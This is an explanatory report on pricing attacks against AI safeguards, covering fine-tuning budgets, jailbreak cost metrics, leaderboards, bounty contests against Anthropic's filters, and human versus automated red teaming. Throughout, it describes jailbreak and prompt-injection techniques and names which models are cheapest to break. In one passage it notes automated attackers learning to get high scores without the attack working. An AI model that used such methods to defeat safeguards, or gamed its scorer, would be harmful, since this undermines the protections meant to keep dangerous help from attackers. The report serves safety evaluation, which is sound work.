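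Below that limit, the budget depends on the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers specify six attributes before testing: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Writing them down first, as medical researchers do with their analysis plans, stops a developer from choosing a weaker attacker after seeing an alarming result. The attributes also show where something other than money limits the attacker. For example, Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would probably have.

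Suppose a developer plans to release a model's weights and is worried about a criminal group with $1 million. It could set the budget like this:

1. Remove the refusals first and treat the cost as zero, because the group can download somebody else's modified copy.
2. Give the model the best tools and agent program that the group could find or build.
3. Fine-tune the model for the harmful task with $1,000, then $10,000, then $100,000, and measure both the dangerous skill and general ability each time.
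4. If the dangerous skill is still improving, continue up to $1 million.
5. Allow for the future. If the cost of a given modification halves every year and people use the model for three years, the group's $1 million will eventually buy what costs $8 million today.

The last step is the least certain, because nobody knows how quickly the cost will fall. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the developer of a hosted model can release it cautiously and monitor its use, but an open-weight developer should either extend the test or keep the weights private.

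## Pricing a break through the safeguards

If a developer keeps a model's weights private, an attacker has to get past the model's safeguards, and a safeguard test should show how much effort that takes. Most published tests report only an attack success rate within a fixed number of tries. Suppose a tester asks two models to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and gives in on the tenth. With a limit of ten tries, the attack success rate is 100% for both. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use this example to argue that testers should also measure the attacker's effort.

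Tries also differ in how much compute they use. In a template attack, the attacker puts the request into a ready-made framing, such as a role-play, and runs the model once. A gradient-based attack uses the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text, and runs the model more than a hundred times per try. A test that allows ten tries of each therefore gives the gradient-based attack much more compute.

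### Counting operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and working backwards through it to calculate gradients takes about twice as many. They also count the operations of any other model involved, such as one that rewrites the prompt or judges whether each answer is harmful.

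For each limit of λ tries, they record the risk R(λ), which is the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded. They also record C(λ), the average number of operations spent per request, counting nothing after a success. Plotting R against C gives a risk-compute curve. The compute to 50% risk is the cost at which the attack first works on half the requests:

C₅₀ = min { C(λ) : R(λ) ≥ 0.5 }

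Suppose an attacker has four requests. The attack works on the first try for one, on the third try for another, and never for the other two. After up to three tries on each request, the risk is 50%, and the attacker has used 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10 tries, or 2.5 per request. If each try takes 10 trillion operations, the compute to reach 50% risk is 25 trillion operations per request.

The results for Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, show how far the two measures can diverge.

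| Attack | Compute to 50% risk (trillion operations) | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 399.7 | 73% |
| Prompts rewritten by another model | 38.9 | 97% |
| Templates | 22.8 | 94% |

The gradient-based attack needs more than 17 times as much compute as templates to reach 50% risk, even though the success rate of templates is only about 1.3 times as high.

A developer who tested only an expensive attack could easily overestimate how much safer larger models are. Going from the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion one raises the cost of the gradient-based attack 20-fold but the cost of the template attack only 2.8-fold, and an attacker would choose templates. A single price per model can also hide weak spots. In one model with extra safety training, the cost of the template attack varied about fivefold between types of harm and was far lower for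 cybercrime than for harassment.

If an attack never reaches 50% within the limit, the number of operations it needs counts as infinite. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore also calculate the average risk gained per operation. On one version of the Tulu 3 model, neither the gradient-based attack nor automatic rewriting reached 50%, but rewriting gained about seven times as much risk per operation.

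The 17-fold gap is approximate. The totals are supposed to include the judge, a model with 8 billion parameters that reads every answer. At the average input length that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, their formula gives at least 29 trillion operations per reading. That exceeds the total for the template attack, so either the lengths or the totals must be wrong. Leaving the judge out would probably widen the gap, because the judge adds a similar amount of computation to each try of either attack.

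The study also tested only small models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and none had the filters or account bans that protect a commercial chatbot. The limit of ten tries is low, so a model that would break on the eleventh may look impossible to break.

All of these attacks cost very little money. A gradient-based run against 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics card. Even at $4.50 an hour, the price of a faster chip in the Princeton study, ten hours would cost $45, or about 23 cents per request. The framework is useful for ranking attacks and models, but a 17-fold difference would not deter an attacker when the more expensive attack costs less than 25 cents per request.

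### FAR.AI's search for reusable jailbreaks

Ehghaghi and colleagues count the cost of attacking each request separately. FAR.AI's leaderboard instead puts a price on finding a universal jailbreak, which the attacker pays once and can then reuse. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly by adapting ideas from published papers, code repositories and online forums. An attack combines several techniques, and more than 100 million combinations are valid. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together by hand.

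They aimed these at 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions whose content is dangerous in itself, and half stated a harmful purpose openly. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team narrowed them down separately for each model and field:

1. Try the combination on 8 requests and keep it if it works on at least half.
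2. Try it on 24 new requests and again keep it if it works on at least half.
3. Try it on all 72. If it works on at least 75%, it counts as a universal jailbreak for that field.

| Model | Found in 1,000 random combinations | Average cost per find | Found in 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 | 0 |
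| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 | 0 |

The expert found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the random search while trying half as many combinations. Per combination, the expert's success rate was 12 times as high on Grok and 26 times as high on Gemini. But both did best in the same fields, and their results had a correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of a field with one of these two models. A cheap random search was therefore enough to show where the defences were weak, though it greatly understated the problem.

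Newer models weren't always safer. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four fields, the expert found a similar number or more on Grok 4.5.

### From attempts to dollars

The $58 is FAR.AI's total spending on Grok 4.5 divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, and may need it for a particular field. Timm and colleagues estimate that cost separately, for an attacker who works through the combinations in random order, gives each a quick screening and fully tests only those that pass. In slightly simplified notation:

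cost = c × [K₁ + s(K₂ − K₁)] × (V / W) × D

Here c is the average price of one attempt, K₁ is the number of attempts in the screening (8), and s is the share of combinations that pass it. K₂ is the number of attempts in the full test (103), which is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. V is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both stages. D is at least 1 and corrects for near-duplicates, since ten variations on one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks.

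Suppose an attempt costs 3 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screening, 20 in 1,000 pass both stages, and D is 2. The attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination on average, and tries 1,000/20 × 2 = 100 combinations. The total is 1,750 attempts, which cost $52.50.

The formula covers only the cost of these attempts. If the developer flags every attempt and bans an account after 20 flagged requests, the same attacker also needs 88 accounts. The formula also leaves out the attacker's labour and the cost of building the tools.

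On this measure, one universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 for chemistry and $206 for cyber. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581, above the "under $300" in FAR.AI's announcement. An attacker who skips the screening pays five to eleven times as much, up to $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the dollar figures changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

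The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore wrongly states that an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field cost $58.

The automated grader may also partly explain the biology result. When people checked a sample of 600 answers, they found that the grader had missed 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of successes at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% threshold. Ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass, so the misses can't have been spread that evenly, but some biology jailbreaks may have gone uncounted.

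### What lies behind the $14,200 floor

When a search finds no working combination, FAR.AI applies a standard statistical rule. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations in the whole pool work. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 333 combinations on average to find one that works, which FAR.AI estimates would cost $14,200.

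The floor is an average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, an attacker with a tenth of the money would still have nearly a 10% chance of finding one. In a pool of 100 million combinations, that rate would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks, so many could exist even if testing found none.

FAR.AI also gives the same figure, $14,200, for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five fields, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. Under the formula, that figure should vary with each model's price per attempt, so it seems to reflect the size of the test more than the strength of any one model's defences.

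The techniques were also static, meaning the attacker sets every message in advance. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, such as the automated method UK AISI developed against the best-defended systems. These work better on strong defences but cost too much to run across so many combinations and requests. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

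An attacker willing to hold a long conversation might find a different model easiest to break than one who sends a single message. Cisco (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation and found that the change in success rate ranged from −35 to +55 percentage points, depending on the model.

FAR.AI plans to add new models as developers release them, but the July prices already cover an older generation of models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, calls that model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview gives no price or number of hours, so readers can't tell how large the improvement is.

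### Hours of expert work

UK AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In its December 2025 trends report, it compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The experts broke the earlier model in 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked. The later model required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

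This shows that much stronger safeguards are possible, but not that safeguards in general improved 40-fold in six months. The comparison covers only two models, and UK AISI doesn't name them, so they may come from different developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said that the latest models from different companies could take anywhere from 30 minutes to five hours to break. If one of the two models came from a more careful developer, that alone could account for much of the difference. On the other hand, the testers keep inventing better attacks, and if their attacks had improved by the time they tested the later model, the 40-fold figure understates how much stronger its safeguards were.

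Developers strengthen safeguards by devoting resources to them, not simply by building more capable models. In a public attack competition, UK AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

UK AISI's blog listed no newer comparison of this kind by late October 2026, but The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, a later model. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks.

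FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5, in the week of June 29, and found no universal jailbreak in any field. It may have faced a stronger defence than UK AISI did, because OpenAI had updated the safeguards several times since UK AISI's test. UK AISI couldn't verify the final version. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent, reports that UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it fixed those particular attacks.

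These fixes may explain the whole difference. But it is just as likely that skilled people can find attacks in an afternoon that a random search through known tricks would miss at any budget. At an assumed $150 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $900, far less than $14,200. A clean result from the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards would stop an attacker who has such an expert.

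### Dollars, operations or hours

Dollars are the easiest unit to compare with an attacker's budget. By FAR.AI's estimates, a hobbyist with $1,000, the budget of an OC1 operation, can afford a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in any field except biology. However, the developer sets the price of each attempt, so doubling that price would make the model look twice as robust without any change to its safeguards.

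Counting computing operations avoids this problem and puts very different kinds of attack on one scale. But the calculation requires the model's number of parameters, which the developers of leading closed models rarely publish. The measure also leaves out human effort, so a skilled person's week of thinking adds nothing to the total.

Measuring effort in hours accounts for that skill, which seems to matter most against the strongest safeguards. But Davies called time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric", and an hour of his team's work isn't a standard unit, because the team has years of practice and a stock of earlier attacks. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar jailbreak. A terrorist may not be able to buy six hours of a comparable expert's time for $900, because there are few such experts and most would refuse.

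No single unit works for every attacker, so testers should publish the quantities behind the price: attempts, tokens, hours worked and the experience of the people who worked them. Readers can then estimate what a break would require from the attacker they have in mind. Someone worried about hobbyists might look mainly at the dollars, while someone worried about a criminal group with its own jailbreaking expert would look at the hours.

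### Why the cheapest model matters most

An attacker refused by one model can try another, so if several models can do the job, the attacker pays only the lowest price. FAR.AI estimates the price for chemistry at $102 for Grok 4.5, $307 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and over $14,200 for the other two. If Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break, an attacker who could use Grok would still pay $102. If Grok's developer matched the strongest models, the attacker would pay $307. If Google did so too, the price would rise at least 46-fold. Strengthening the weakest models' safeguards therefore raises the attacker's costs the most, but the developers who take safety most seriously can't do this for their competitors.

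Attackers often need the fewest resources to get harmful help from an open-weight model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, September 2026) tested six models on 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks, many of which used tricks to get past refusals. The most permissive, an open-weight model, gave harmful and usable answers to 44% of the requests. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%. The researchers work for Scale AI, which sells red teaming, but the gap is consistent with FAR.AI's earlier finding that a trivial attack defeated the safeguards of a leading Chinese open-weight model.

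The model that is cheapest to break matters only if it is good enough for the attacker's purpose. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct, so its prices don't show which models an attacker could substitute for one another.

UK AISI has estimated that recent open-weight models are about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on the best closed model can therefore keep its newest hacking abilities from most attackers for roughly half a year, until they can download a similar model. UK AISI calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", and defenders can use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same help.

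A developer could cap the budget for a safeguard test at the price of equally good help elsewhere, as it can for fine-tuning, but ending the test there would be risky. A rival may repair the cheaper model's safeguards or withdraw the model, and attackers would then turn to the next cheapest. A developer should therefore know the price of breaking its own model's safeguards, even while a rival's price is lower, and publish both prices together.

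## What human and automated red teams find for the effort

In FAR.AI's tests, one expert's choices produced far more universal jailbreaks than a random search did. But UK AISI's automated attack got through filters that had withstood thousands of hours of human effort. Other studies have data on human and automated attackers, though they rarely count the same thing. Depending on the study, they count every message, people who eventually succeed, or only attacks that work on a whole list of questions.

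### People and scripts on Crucible

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of records from Crucible, a site where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. In each challenge the attacker must obtain a hidden string, usually by getting a language model to reveal it. The data cover 1,674 users, 30 challenges and 214,271 attempts, of which 4,214 succeeded, or about one in 51.

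Users solved 47.6% of the challenges they attempted entirely by hand and 69.5% of those on which they used a script. They used scripts in only 347 of about 6,600 pairings of a user with a challenge. The success rate was 76.9% in the 160 pairings with only scripted attempts and 63.1% in the 187 that also included manual attempts. Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones.

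These figures don't show that a given person would do better by switching to scripts, because users chose their own method and those who can write a script probably already know more about AI systems. Someone who solves a challenge in two minutes doesn't need a script, so the quickest wins all count as manual. The labels also partly depend on persistence. Mulla and colleagues first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and most sessions with ten or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier on those labels. A user who gave up after five requests therefore usually counts as a manual failure.

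Manual attempts seem to have succeeded more often than automated ones. The study reports averages of 8 attempts per manual session and 472.5 per automated session, but the second figure can't be right, because 868 automated sessions of that length would contain nearly twice as many attempts as the whole dataset. If the manual average is correct, about 72 attempts remain for each automated session. That works out to roughly one solved challenge per 50 manual attempts and one per 260 automated attempts. Automated attempts take so little effort that this difference may not matter, unless the target bans accounts.

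The two methods also found different attacks. One script succeeded on its 614th attempt by trying small changes of wording, an approach a person would probably have abandoned. One person got a secret on the twelfth try by turning the request into a guessing game.

### Fixed lists and attacks that adapt

A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user.

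The automated attacks all work by repeatedly proposing candidate prompts, scoring how close each came to working, and using the best to write the next batch. In one version, reinforcement learning improves the attacking model as it goes. In another, a language model rewrites a growing pool of candidates. The team checked the successes by hand because automated attackers sometimes learn to get high scores without the attack working.

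Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The most resistant, a filter called PIGuard, still let through 71% of them. Success against another defence, MELON, rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

Static tests can be badly misleading, as the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show. The standard prompt-injection template never worked on the model, either with no added defence or with any of seven. The adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 81% of the same scenarios, typically after 38 to 110 queries. A developer who ran only the static test would have credited the defences with a perfect score, even though the model scored the same without them.

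Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break. Their success rates therefore show that the defences can fail, but are little help in estimating the resources an attacker would need.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found a similar gap on stronger targets. An automated campaign sent 7,826 harmful requests to three Anthropic models. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

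| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six static disguises per request | at most 1.0% | at most 0.2% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The percentages in the table are shares of requests. Those for the static disguises are calculated as if every success was on a different request. The adaptive search could send more prompts per request than the other attacks, so its advantage per prompt is smaller than its advantage per request. But it usually succeeded within one or two rounds of refinement.

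The results depended as much on the judging as on the attack. In one part of the campaign, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes flagged by the attack's own scorer. A red team that trusted such a scorer would report more than six times the true number of breaks.

A static list of attacks can still be useful when a team has only a few tries. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares ways to order 30 published attacks when each request allows five tries. On GPT-5.2, trying the attacks in order of past success broke 36% of requests on the first try, 69% within three and 77% within five. When a language model also matched the attacks to each request, the figures rose slightly, to 39%, 74% and 79%.

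An attack's past success predicted its results less well once the target had an added defence. Matching attacks to requests raised first-try success by 19 points against a defence that tries to reconstruct what the user really wants. Feedback from earlier requests in the same test also became more useful when defences had made the old rankings out of date. A red team should therefore re-rank its attacks whenever the developer changes the safeguards.

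Neither the 77% on GPT-5.2 nor the 1% or less that static disguises achieved on Anthropic's models is a general success rate for "known attacks". The two studies used different targets and different attacks, and the library of 30 includes methods that search for a working prompt, so the figures need not conflict.

### Five hundred people against one search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

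This compares a crowd with a single run, and a crowd can succeed even if each member would probably fail. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the search beat the other two, so one run of the search was about as good as a strong contestant. Its results varied a lot between runs, so restarting it would probably help. If each run had an independent 69% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time. The gain would be smaller if the method can't break some scenarios at all.

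Per attempt, people and the automated search had more similar success rates than the headline result suggests. Both attacked GPT-5 Mini with a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Of the human submissions, 0.2% to 0.3% worked, or one in 330 to 500. The search broke 69% of its scenarios, typically in 38 queries, and used all 800 queries on each of the rest, which averages roughly 400 queries per scenario broken. The comparison is rough because the people faced only one of the search's scenarios.

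The search used encodings, other languages, unusual formats and fake system messages, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. This suggests that automation is good at finding which known trick works on a target, and that a team looking for new kinds of attack still needs people.

Human red teamers vary widely in skill. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a contest with more than 200 players, in which about 98% of active players completed the introductory task and 34% completed the final one. Many solved very little. A red team of five people picked at random from that pool would have about a 13% chance of including nobody from the top third. A short trial before hiring would be a cheap way to avoid this.

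### Prize contests against Anthropic's filters

Anthropic has repeatedly paid outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the first two contests.

In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Nobody won the top prize of $15,000. The second was a public demonstration in February 2025 with eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. It drew 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

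The contest took 925 hours and $13,750 in prize money per entrant who passed every level, or 3,700 hours per universal jailbreak. The prize money worked out to about $15 an hour. At $150 an hour, the 3,700 hours would have cost $555,000. However, the organiser of a contest can't choose who enters, and most of the hours come from people who find nothing.

Comparing the two contests doesn't show how results change with effort alone, because Anthropic changed the filters between them. The prototype in the first contest refused too many harmless questions for ordinary use. The demonstration was easier than a real attack, because participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week.

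*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports later bounties on four versions of the filters. The paper counts a break as high-risk if it answers at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
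| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk break, which took its finder 30 hours. Breaks per attempt fell at almost every step, but the counts are small. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced half the questions and changed the prizes before the last two tests, so the tests differed in more than their filters.

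Total hours across a crowd overstate how long a capable attacker needs. The people who found the four complete jailbreaks of the oldest version reported taking an average of 27 hours. Dividing total contest hours by the number of breaks would give a much larger figure, because the total includes time spent by everyone who failed.

The third version is the clearest evidence that a contest can miss jailbreaks that skilled people find with automated tools. The contest allowed many attempts, but no bounty participant got answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

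A successful attack may also produce less useful answers than it appears to. Many of the attacks that got past the older filters disguised the request and the answer, which makes the model's task harder. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 32% under one and 49% under the other. Red teams should therefore check that an answer is correct as well as detailed. They should also attack the whole system, because Cunningham and colleagues found that ordinary software bugs could let harmful requests through however good the filters were.

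### What the organiser asks for

A contest's rules affect which flaws people report. Simon Willison, a programmer, criticised Anthropic's first bounty for its goal of a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. An attacker might need only three of the ten answers. In later bounties, Anthropic scaled the prize with the number of questions answered, though it shifted money back towards universal jailbreaks for the last two versions. It also gave participants sample questions and marking schemes, which improved the quality of submissions.

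In Nasr and colleagues' competition, shorter successful prompts scored higher, so people who had already won kept submitting to improve their scores. This produced a large and varied set of attacks, but it also made the number of successes a poor measure of how weak each defence was.

Instructions matter for automated red teams too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which only the instructions and the target varied. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each to name one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail. The same attacking model then followed each of the 45 resulting versions against five open-weight models.

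Attacks worked best when the instructions named either a broad kind of harm or one very specific harm, and less well when they named something in between. Short and long instructions both worked better than medium-length ones. Attacks were more successful when the instructions included examples and less successful when they explicitly defined harm. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns with a leading model as both attacker and target.

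The evidence on broad and specific requests is stronger than the rest because the researchers varied the level of detail directly. They didn't vary length, examples and definitions separately from the five original texts, so another feature of those texts could explain the differences. The simulations also can't show that people would respond in the same way. Still, rewriting instructions takes very little effort, so a red team could run the same test with several versions and publish all of them.

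Time limits in the exercises Feffer and colleagues reviewed ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. They kept resource limits fixed in their own simulations, so they didn't measure how much more a red team finds with extra time. Other results suggest that this depends on the target. On Crucible, people who solved a challenge took a median of 22 minutes, so half an hour is often enough for an easy target. The complete jailbreaks of Anthropic's later filters took an average of 27 hours for one version and 100 hours for another. A half-hour session would almost certainly have missed them, and even two weeks of full-time work, about 80 hours, is less than the average for the second version.

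### Better attacking models

An automated red team is also limited by the model that runs the attack. Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) measured this most directly in *AIRTBench*, testing 12 models on 70 Crucible challenges. Most models had ten runs at each challenge, with up to 100 steps per run.

| Attacking model | Challenges solved at least once | Successful runs | Successful runs on hard challenges |
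|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 46.9% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 34.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 16.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20.3% | 0% |
| Llama 4 17B | 7 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest attacker, cost an average of $6.70 per run, or about $14 per successful run. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost an average of $0.13 per run, or about $0.77 per successful run, but it solved 16 fewer challenges. A cheap attacker is the better choice for a team that wants many breaks of an easy target, but a strong one is worth paying for when the team wants to know whether a hard target can be broken.

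Part of the spread reflects how well the models formatted their commands rather than how well they attacked. The commands had to follow a particular format, and several models often got it wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro made formatting errors in 81% of its runs, and Qwen 32B made them in nearly all of its runs.

Success rates also varied widely by type of flaw. The six best models averaged 49% on challenges that involve manipulating a model through its prompt, but only 11% on recovering information about a model's training data or inner workings and 7% on exploiting the surrounding system. None of the 12 models solved a challenge called extractor2, which 99 of 444 people solved.

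Dawson and colleagues also report that models were more than 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges. This is probably a large exaggeration, because the human times, which run to hundreds of hours, appear to include all the time between a person's first attempt and their success, even sleep and weeks away from the problem.

All these attackers are old, and current models would surely do better, but the newer studies don't isolate how much better. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, which may partly explain why the newer target looked weaker.

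In *AgenticRed*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) kept the attacking model fixed and improved the program around it. GPT-5 designed a series of attack programs, tested them and built on the best. Against Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model, the resulting program reached a 96% success rate, compared with 60% for the best method designed by people. Another grader scored its attacks only 0.58 on average, so the 96% probably includes some answers of little use to an attacker. But the improvement was large on both measures. A red team that reuses last year's attack program may therefore fall behind even if it upgrades the attacking model.

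### Dividing the budget

Mulla and colleagues' data seem to favour automation, while the competition run by Nasr and colleagues seems to favour people. Much of this conflict disappears when the comparisons use the same unit. A script or a search does about as well as a good individual, or better, but a large crowd does better than one search. The crowd's advantage comes from variety, which a red team can get with fewer resources by using a few experts with different backgrounds and restarting the software several times.

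It makes sense to spend the next dollar wherever it is likely to find the most important new break. Suppose an automated search costs $5 to run on each request and breaks one request in 20, so each break costs $100. An expert costs $1,200 a day and finds a new technique on one day in four, so each technique costs $4,800. The team should start with the search. After a few rounds the easy breaks are gone, and the search might succeed only once in 2,000 runs, at $10,000 per break. The expert is then cheaper. When the expert finds a new technique, the team gives it to the search as a starting point, and the cost of automated breaks falls again.

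A red team should weigh what it spends to find a jailbreak against the harm that jailbreak could cause. One universal jailbreak for biological weapons may matter more than a thousand defamatory articles, so a team worried about biological weapons should bring in experts well before automated search stops finding new jailbreaks. It should tell the experts how the safeguards work and give them software to test variations on their ideas.

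In the Crucible data, users who combined typing with scripts solved fewer challenges than users who relied on scripts alone. This may not count against mixing the two, because many of the mixed cases could be people who turned to a script after getting stuck on a harder problem. The experts who broke Anthropic's third set of filters are better evidence for a red team, because they succeeded with automated tools on a target where a contest with 569,000 attempts had found no universal jailbreak.

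## Estimating what a larger budget would find, and when to stop

The contest to break Anthropic's filters was unusually large, with 569,000 attempts on one version. Most red teams make far fewer attempts than the attackers they simulate, so they have to estimate what a larger effort would have found.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a red team makes 3,000 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). This drops to 5% when np is about 3, so the team can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n, or 0.1% here. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and FAR.AI used it for its $14,200 floor.

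An attack success rate of 0.1% per attempt means little protection against an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or 99.995%.

To be confident that this attacker has at most a 5% chance, the developer has to show that the rate is much lower:

1. The attacker's chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For N = 10,000, this equals 5% when p is about 5.1 in a million.
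2. By the rule of three, showing that p is below 5.1 in a million takes about 585,000 attempts without a success.

The red team would need about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, and this ratio is nearly the same for any large number of attempts. The ratio is high because the developer wants two safety margins. Requiring 95% confidence multiplies the attempts needed by about 3, and tolerating only a one in twenty chance that the attacker succeeds multiplies them by about 20.

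| Highest acceptable chance that the attacker succeeds | Clean attempts needed against 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43,000 | 4 |
| 10% | 285,000 | 28 |
| 5% | 585,000 | 58 |
| 1% | 3 million | 300 |

A red team that matches the attacker's 10,000 attempts and finds nothing can be 95% confident only that the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is below 95%. A developer could make a more favourable assumption, for example that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the test. Even then, it would need about 190,000 attempts without a success, 19 times the attacker's number, to put the attacker's chance at 5%.

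Developers can sometimes afford brute force. At 3 cents per message, 585,000 attempts cost about $17,500. But at $10 each, the average for UK AISI's long hacking runs, the same number would cost nearly $6 million. When attempts are expensive or attackers are more persistent, the developer needs a way to learn more from each failed attempt.

### Forecasting from near misses

A refusal doesn't show how close the model came to complying. Models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails a thousand times may work on the next try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call a prompt's chance of producing the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be:

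1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
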